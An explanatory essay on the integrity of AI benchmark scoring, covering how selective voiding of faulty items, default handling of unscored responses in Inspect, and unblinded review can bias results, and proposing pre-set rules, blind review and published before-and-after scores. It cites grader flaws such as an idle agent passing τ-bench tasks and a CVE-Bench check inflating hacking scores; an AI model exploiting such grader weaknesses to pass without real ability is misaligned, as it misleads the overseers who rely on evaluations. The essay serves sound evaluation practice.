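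Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items, and 20 of the items are faulty, ten that it passed and ten that it failed. Voiding all 20 gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. A developer that looks for faults only among the failures voids ten items and reports 60 out of 90, or 67%. One that looks only among the passes reports 50 out of 90, or 56%. An outside expert who checked the voided items would agree with every decision, because all of them are faulty. The bias comes from the faulty items that nobody examined. This can happen without dishonesty, since people look harder at results they did not expect.

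Financial ties raise a similar suspicion. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The 2026 corrections raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tiers 1–3 by almost the same factor, which is some evidence that Epoch did not favour its funder.

### Rules fixed before the results

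Before running any model, an evaluator can write down what will count as a faulty item and what will happen to it. This prevents anyone from later inventing a reason to exclude the items a model failed. Some software makes such rules part of the test. One example in LatticeFlow AI's *Action Rules* excludes from the score every sample that a language detector labels as non-English. These rules can also refer to the model's output, so a rule fixed in advance can still remove different items for different models. A rule that depends only on the item avoids this.

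Evaluators can also decide in advance when to check more carefully. The testing organization ETS normally has one rater score each task, but adds at least one more if the candidate's total is close to the pass mark, according to its *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring*. Evaluators of AI models could similarly commit to a full audit whenever a score falls within five points above or below a danger threshold. This would prevent the developer from asking for an audit only when it disliked the result.

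### Unscored responses in Inspect

If an evaluator sets no rule, the software's default applies. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for running evaluations, treats the tested model's failures differently from the grader's. Under the institute's *Scoring Policy*, an answer in the wrong format normally counts as incorrect. If a model grader's output contains no readable verdict, Inspect records the response as unscored and leaves it out of the denominator. If the evaluator has set Inspect to continue after errors, a run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict scores 1 out of 2, or 50%, because Inspect leaves out the last two.

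By default, Inspect leaves responses out of the score when the grader fails to give a verdict. This is reasonable, since a model should not lose marks because its grader malfunctioned. But the grader may malfunction most often on long or unusual answers. Suppose it gives verdicts on 80 of 100 responses and passes 48. Inspect would report 60%, while the score with all 100 verdicts could be from 48% to 68%.

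Inspect also reports how many samples it scored and how many it did not, which lets readers calculate that range. But these counts can miss attempts that received no verdict. If the model attempts an item twice, and the grader passes one attempt and gives no verdict on the other, the default averaging records a full pass and no unscored sample. If this happened on every item, half of all attempts would have no verdict, yet the unscored count would be zero. The records of individual attempts still show which verdicts are missing, so an evaluator should publish counts from those.

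A custom scorer can also return nothing. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* recommends this only for samples outside the scorer's scope, such as essays in a test of code. Inspect then creates no score and doesn't count the sample as unscored. An evaluator who did this for responses that were just hard to judge would remove them from both the score and the unscored count.

### Who reviews the items, and what they know

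ETS removes identifying information from candidates' responses, and raters who score a resubmitted task cannot see its earlier scores. Reviewers of AI responses could likewise work without seeing the model's name or the original verdict. This would make it harder to favor their employer's model, or to assume that a strong model's failure must be the item's fault. Reviewers may still recognize a model's style, but they can avoid that problem by judging the item and its answer key before they see any response. Mixing in some undisputed items would keep them from knowing which ones are disputed.

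Reviewers also need to examine passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Those tasks were deliberately impossible, and the grader checked only that the agent had left the database unchanged. The idle agent outscored one based on GPT-4o, and studying only failures would not have revealed the fault.

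An auditor may also look for a particular fault only where they would like to find it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, guarded against this by checking every benchmark for each of 15 kinds of failure. It recorded all 120 results, including those where the failure was absent, and kept the question of whether a failure occurred separate from how much it changed the score.

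Corrections should apply equally to every model. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* warns about exams in which a second rater reads only some of the responses. If the exam body resolves disagreements on those, the first rater's errors remain in the other candidates' scores. A developer creates the same unfairness by having experts review disputed verdicts on its own model but not on competitors' models. It can avoid this by rescoring every model, or by rerunning every model after a repair.

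### Appeals and bounties

An appeals process brings in people who have a reason to look for errors that the evaluator missed. In 2006, a routine request to verify one score on the SAT, a US college admissions test, led the College Board to discover a systemic scoring problem. Fox News reported that the board rescanned every test from that sitting and two others. The appeal was useful mainly because it led to this wider check, which did not depend on who had complained.

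The College Board's remedy was still one-sided. It found 613 people whose scores were too high but chose not to report those errors to colleges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stung by SAT Grading Errors, College Board Launches Reform Measures*. It did not want to penalize students for its own mistakes, a reason that does not apply to an AI model.

Appeals also tend to come from whoever would gain from a correction. Developers will mostly challenge items their models failed in a capability ranking, and items their models passed in a danger test. An error bounty, which pays outsiders for each fault that reviewers confirm, can counter this if it pays the same whether the correction raises or lowers the score. But outsiders can't check items they can't see, and only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public.

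### Version records and both sets of scores

A numbered version with a changelog prevents an evaluator from quietly replacing a test and comparing new scores with old ones. Epoch's changelog gives the date and the number of problems Epoch corrected and removed, and links to the old version. It does not give a reason for each change, so readers cannot use it to check whether Epoch applied the same standard throughout.

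A test can also change without anyone editing it. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. They recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark comes out.

Publishing scores from before and after a correction shows how much the correction changes the results. Zhu and colleagues did this for CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. To detect one kind of database attack, the grader looked for a "SLEEP" command in the database log, even though the command might never have run. This mistake inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. The correction was sound, even though it lowered a measure of hacking ability, as a developer facing a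 danger threshold would want. The direction of a change is a reason to examine it closely, but it cannot prove bias by itself.

### When the audit is faulty

A correction can also produce a wanted result by accident. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, a paper from July, examined their own attempt to check five safety benchmarks with two small open models. Their method edits test items and measures how much the score changes. Edits to format or wording should make little difference, while edits to the substance, such as turning a safe request into an unsafe one, usually should. They summarized the results as

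ratio = *A* / max(*F*, *W*, 0.01),

where *A*, *F* and *W* are the average changes in score after edits to substance, format and wording. A ratio above 1 means that substance mattered more. They found five kinds of failure in their software and methods.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the scorer | On two benchmarks, changes to the answer labels had no effect on the text the scorer used |
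| Unreadable answers | The software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong |
| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's method | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype |
| Incorrect margins of error | The calculation separated each item from its edited versions |
| A ratio that does not suit the benchmark | On a bias test, a fair model should not change its answers, but the ratio treats no change as a bad result |

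While repairing the first failure, Li and colleagues introduced another scoring error. The new scorer searched the model's 50 most likely next tokens for certain words, usually found none, and returned a default answer instead. Format and wording edits therefore appeared to change nothing, while edits to substance produced a change of 0.2 only because the answer keys had changed. Under the formula, the ratio would be 0.2 / 0.01, or 20, which looks better than the 13.0 and 8.3 they later obtained for the two model-benchmark pairs with the fewest problems. They noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

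They propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone treats its result as confirmatory, meaning firm enough to rely on.

| Check | Requirement | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 20% of edits fail to reach the scorer, and the software can read at least 95% of answers | Partly implemented |
| 2 | The score on unedited items beats a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors | Implemented |
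| 3 | Format or wording edits change the score by at least 0.02, so the ratio does not divide by almost nothing | Implemented |
| 4 | Margins of error keep each item together with its edited versions | Implemented |
| 5 | The audit states whether a good model should change its answers | Proposed |
| 6 | Every scoring repair includes an inspection of the outputs and a test that would catch the old bug | Proposed |

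Of the ten pairs, three were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check and two were exploratory. None could have been confirmatory, because a pair had to pass all six checks and the last two were not yet implemented. The lack of confirmatory results is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks. The stronger finding is that these failures occurred in a real audit, although one small case is not enough to estimate how common they are.

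Li and colleagues registered their plan in advance but then dropped a third model after the first runs and skipped a planned human check. Registration let readers see these changes, though it did not prevent them, and the researchers labeled their later analyses exploratory. They also recommend logging how each error was found, what the wrong number looked like, whether a repair caused it and how far the fix moved the result. Evaluators could keep the same log for item corrections. The six checks do not protect against gaming, so a developer could pass them all and still choose which items to question.

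### Published guidance

Guidance for benchmark builders covers how to document changes better than it covers the motives for making them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their checklist includes verifying every item, explaining changes to a reused dataset and comparing results on the old and new versions. They also suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each skipped step.

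Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether a task requires the intended ability, whether the grading identifies success correctly, and how builders report the results. Under the checklist, builders should estimate the effect of any flaw they cannot avoid. Of the ten popular benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and none met every reporting criterion. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to its own benchmark and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

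Neither checklist requires evaluators to set exclusion rules before seeing results or to hide the model's identity from reviewers. The checklists are mainly for people building a benchmark, who may have no model of their own to favour. A developer correcting a test of its own model also needs these two safeguards.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations published in 2014, put more weight on scoring as a continuing duty. In an instructional module on quality control in scoring, Allalouf, Gutentag and Baumer (2017) quote their requirement that those responsible for scoring "establish and document quality control processes and criteria". The Standards also call for comparable treatment of test-takers during scoring, the principle behind Measurement Incorporated's warning. They were written for human candidates. *Results from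 NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025) reports that respondents, who were members of one of the three associations, asked for the next edition to cover AI and automation.

### Delay, expense and secrecy

Blind review, audits of passes and new runs for every model all take time and money. Delay hurts a developer waiting to release a model, but if the model is already in use, the public bears the risk while reviewers argue. A short, fixed period for objections, like the three working days in Spain's medical exams, limits both problems. Applying one correction to all saved answers and publishing both scores costs little, so expense is not a good reason to skip those steps. The more expensive steps are easiest to justify when a score is close to a threshold.

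Publishing test items also has risks. Developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and some biology questions could help an attacker. An evaluator can instead let a few outside experts inspect the secret items under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the number of changes, the reason for each type of change and the effect on every model's score. Readers still have to trust those experts, so the developer should not be the only one choosing them.

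The most serious objection to fixed rules is that they can preserve known errors. If CVE-Bench's evaluators had promised to void only items with wrong answer keys, they would have had to keep counting attacks that never ran. A better rule allows unforeseen corrections but requires the evaluator to publish both the score under the original plan and the corrected score, and to state that the correction was decided later. The dispute matters little if both scores lead to the same decision. Otherwise, someone independent of the developer should decide whether the fault is real, preferably before learning how the correction would change the score.
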